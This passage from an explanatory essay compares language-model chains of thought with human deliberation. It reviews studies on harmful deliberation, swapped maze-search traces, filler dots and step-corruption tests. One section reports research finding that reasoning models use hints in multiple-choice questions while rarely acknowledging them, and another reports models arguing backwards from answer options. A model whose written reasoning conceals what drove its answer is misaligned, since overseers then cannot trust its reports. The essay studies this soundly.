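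The similarity is weaker on more unusual material. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compares people and models on 50 invented strings that resemble words. o4-mini used more tokens on the strings that took people longer, but the overall results didn't support a general match between token counts and human response times.

### Tasks on which thinking harms people

If models resemble people who think slowly, thinking should sometimes make them do worse too. For *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that deliberation harms people's performance. They predicted that thinking would also harm models on three of the tasks, where people do worse because of a limit that models share, such as the difficulty of putting a face into words. They expected no such harm to models on the other three.

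| Task | Why thinking harms people | Effect of thinking on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string fits a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | Mostly harm. GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | Descriptions list features and miss how they are arranged | Harm. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | People look for a general rule | Harm. GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
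| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | Mixed. GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
| Judging when water in tilted cups reaches the rim | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | There are too many details to remember | Mostly help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest set |

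The third task, in which the model had to learn labels for ten vehicles, shows how the harm can arise. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour that identified it. GPT-4o usually learned all ten labels by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it stayed at about eight, probably because it kept applying the 80% rule even though the correct answers were already in its prompt.

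On the apartment task, people saw each detail only briefly and had to rely on memory, while the models could reread everything. Liu and colleagues also compared their approach with 378 earlier tests of whether a chain of thought helps, and found that choosing tasks from the psychology literature turned up significantly more failures. Researchers can therefore use the human comparison to predict where thinking will harm a model, if they know why it harms people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that adapting some of the tasks for models may have removed the harm in the last three tasks.

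The only reasoning model tested, o1-preview, scored 57.7% on 440 of the grammar problems, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. The two models differ in many ways, but GPT-4o's own score fell 23 points when it thought before answering, which shows that thinking alone can cause much of the drop in accuracy.

ARC puzzles and the grammar task both require a model to work out a new rule from examples. More thinking helped o1 with the puzzles but made models worse at the grammar task. A person can usually state the rule of an ARC puzzle in a sentence or two, but the rules of the grammars are much harder to state. Thinking in words may therefore help with an unfamiliar rule mainly when the rule is easy to express in words.

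### Hints that models use but don't mention

Even if models and people get similar results with similar effort, a model's chain of thought may not describe how it reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, but the rate at which models acknowledged this was often below 20%. Jia and Mu cite this result in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies the problem with a different method.

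This shows that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer, but not that the steps the model wrote had no effect. A hint also makes a hard question easy, so the model can use the hint without writing anything down.

People also leave things out when they explain their choices. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Unfaithful explanations therefore do not clearly distinguish models from people, and neither a model's explanation nor a person's is enough to establish what process produced an answer.

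### Corrupted chains

To find out whether the meaning of the steps matters, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes of 30 × 30 squares. Some transformers learned from 500,000 mazes, each with a correct record of an A* search followed by the route. Others learned from the same mazes and routes, but the researchers had swapped the search records between mazes, so that each record described the wrong one. These are the shares of test mazes each version solved:

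| Mazes in training | Chains in training | Solved, mazes without loops | Solved, caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Caves | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| Caves | Swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% |

The caves in the last column come from a different generation method than the training caves, so even the last two rows test a new type of cave. Swapped chains helped at least as much as correct ones, and more on the caves, but mixing the two kinds did worse than using either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern in the chains matters more than whether they are correct.

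Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct routes didn't reliably make the chains more accurate. It raised the share of new mazes, similar to those in training, that the model trained on caves with correct chains solved from 56.2% to 89.1%. But the share of its correct solutions with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that a chain can improve accuracy, even on a new type of maze, without being a sound argument for the answer. But they don't rule out that its meaning sometimes matters. In the treasure-map experiments described earlier, chains that recorded the player's position did far better on distant treasures than chains that described the moves in words. Those models learned from 1,000 maps rather than 500,000, which may have made them much more dependent on a useful record. The maze transformers were also trained only on mazes, while a language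 model has learned what its words mean from a vast amount of other text.

For the transformer trained on mazes without loops, the correlation between chain length and the number of steps A* needed was 0.40 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on caves. A model's effort can therefore stop matching a problem's difficulty when the type of problem changes. The comparisons with human response times would not have shown this if they had used only familiar tasks.

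### Meaningless dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) went further and replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. In their main task, a small transformer sees a list of two-digit items, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. It must decide whether the list contains three items whose first digits add up to a multiple of ten and whose second digits do too. Here 10, 73 and 27 meet the condition, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

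With dots before the answer, the transformer reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. The dots can help because the work splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items, and afterwards it can check whether any third item completes a pair.

The network learned to use the dots only when its training also included written chains that split the problem into the same independent parts. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, didn't teach it to use dots. Dots also can't replace written steps on problems that require long serial computation, such as tracking the cups.

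The experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 showed that large language models can now gain from filler too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about letters. Filler placed before the question didn't help, so the model apparently uses the extra passes to work on the question itself.

Some of the gain from a chain of thought may therefore come from computation that the text doesn't describe. This doesn't mean that o1's chains are mostly filler, since filler improves large models only modestly and, in theory, filler such as dots adds much less computational power than written steps.

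### When the written steps do necessary work

A common reply is that models ignore their written steps only when they don't need them. Jia and Mu tested this by corrupting a single step in a correct chain, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7, deleting everything after it and making the model continue from there. If the answer still comes out right, the model either ignored the bad step or corrected it. If the answer comes out wrong, the written step probably affected it. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a standard model:

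| Type of question | Normal accuracy | Wrong after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

When Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on grade-school problems. The corruptions weren't the same in every test, but difficulty seems to be the main cause of the gap. The model could apparently work out the answers to easy problems regardless of what it had written, but it relied on the text for hard ones.

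The pattern was less clear in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where corrupted steps led to fewer wrong answers overall. This could mean that a reasoning model's answers depend less on the text, or that the model is better at detecting mistakes, which is what reasoning training should achieve. Jia and Mu couldn't distinguish these explanations reliably, because the split between ignored and corrected steps depended heavily on how they instructed the model that sorted the responses.

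*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a simpler method, removing one step at a time. For o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, and almost no single step was enough on its own to recover the answer. On medical questions, however, removing a step changed the answer only 24% of the time. In most standard models, the steps made little difference.

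Other results are less favourable to reasoning models. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites one group that found models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and others that found the text tends to be faithful when the model can't succeed without it. A single chain could well contain both steps that matter and steps that don't. The written steps are more likely to matter on unusual problems that a model can't solve immediately, but a wrong step is then also more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

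### Human and model reasoning side by side

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares models' chains of thought with records of people thinking aloud, sorting both into elements such as checking one's own progress. Every element in the human records also appeared in the models' chains. The models used more elements and worked step by step, like an outside observer. People more often showed awareness of themselves and their situation. In one example, a person reached the same diagnosis as the model by starting from their own feelings.

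Part of the difference may come from how human thinking is recorded. People who think aloud tend to skip well-practised steps, so the record can look sparser than the thinking behind it. Models also learned from human text, which partly explains any resemblance between the text they write and human reasoning.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts the steps in models' output into categories that teachers use for learning goals, such as remembering, applying and evaluating. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the hidden reasoning and 5.4% of those in the explanations that models gave with their answers. The hidden reasoning therefore looks more like a person thinking aloud than the explanations do, but the evidence is only indirect because it comes from comparing two kinds of model output.

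A chain of thought can also look like deduction without being deduction. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what other people believe or intend. Reasoning models often started from the answer options and tried to justify one of them, instead of working out an answer first. They failed more often when they deliberated longer, and limiting their thinking tokens helped. People also argue backwards from conclusions they like, so this process too may be human-like but unreliable.

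### Human likeness and generalisation

Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both the maze experiments and the disguised planning problems, thinks the human comparison misleads researchers, and he and his colleagues argue against it in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). He suggests that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. On this view, the chain of thought works like words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. The model's words don't have to describe a line of reasoning, as long as they make the right answer more likely to come next.

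Even if he is right, the gains on unusual problems can be real. A method generalises if it still works when the problem changes, and it can do that without resembling human thought. The conventional planning program that solved every disguised Blocksworld problem doesn't think like a person. The transformers trained on swapped chains solved many more caves than those trained on correct ones.

His hypothesis would still lead us to expect retrieval to work well when an unusual problem combines familiar pieces, and badly when it needs a step unlike anything in training. That fits many of the training experiments, but it fits less easily with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on new games, unless training covered very similar games, which outsiders can't check.

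It is also unsafe to make the opposite inference, that a model with a human-like chain of thought will be as robust as a human. A reasoning model can write "wait", reconsider an assumption and still return to the Fibonacci sequence when the problem says the rabbits are infertile. Its chain may also be longer on problems that people find hard, because those problems resemble hard ones in its training data. For example, o1-preview used more tokens on rare tasks than on common ones, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

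Human slow thinking does not guarantee robustness either, and a model that thought exactly like a person would share its weaknesses. Slow thinking made people perform worse on Liu and colleagues' tasks. In the tests where longer thinking lowered models' accuracy, the models focused on irrelevant details, much as people sometimes do.

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. This is reasonable for mathematical proofs, because a proof that passes a checker is correct however the model found it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people also want models to be right for the right reasons, so they can trust answers they can't check. For those answers, a plausible chain of thought is weak support until someone tests whether changing its steps changes the conclusion.
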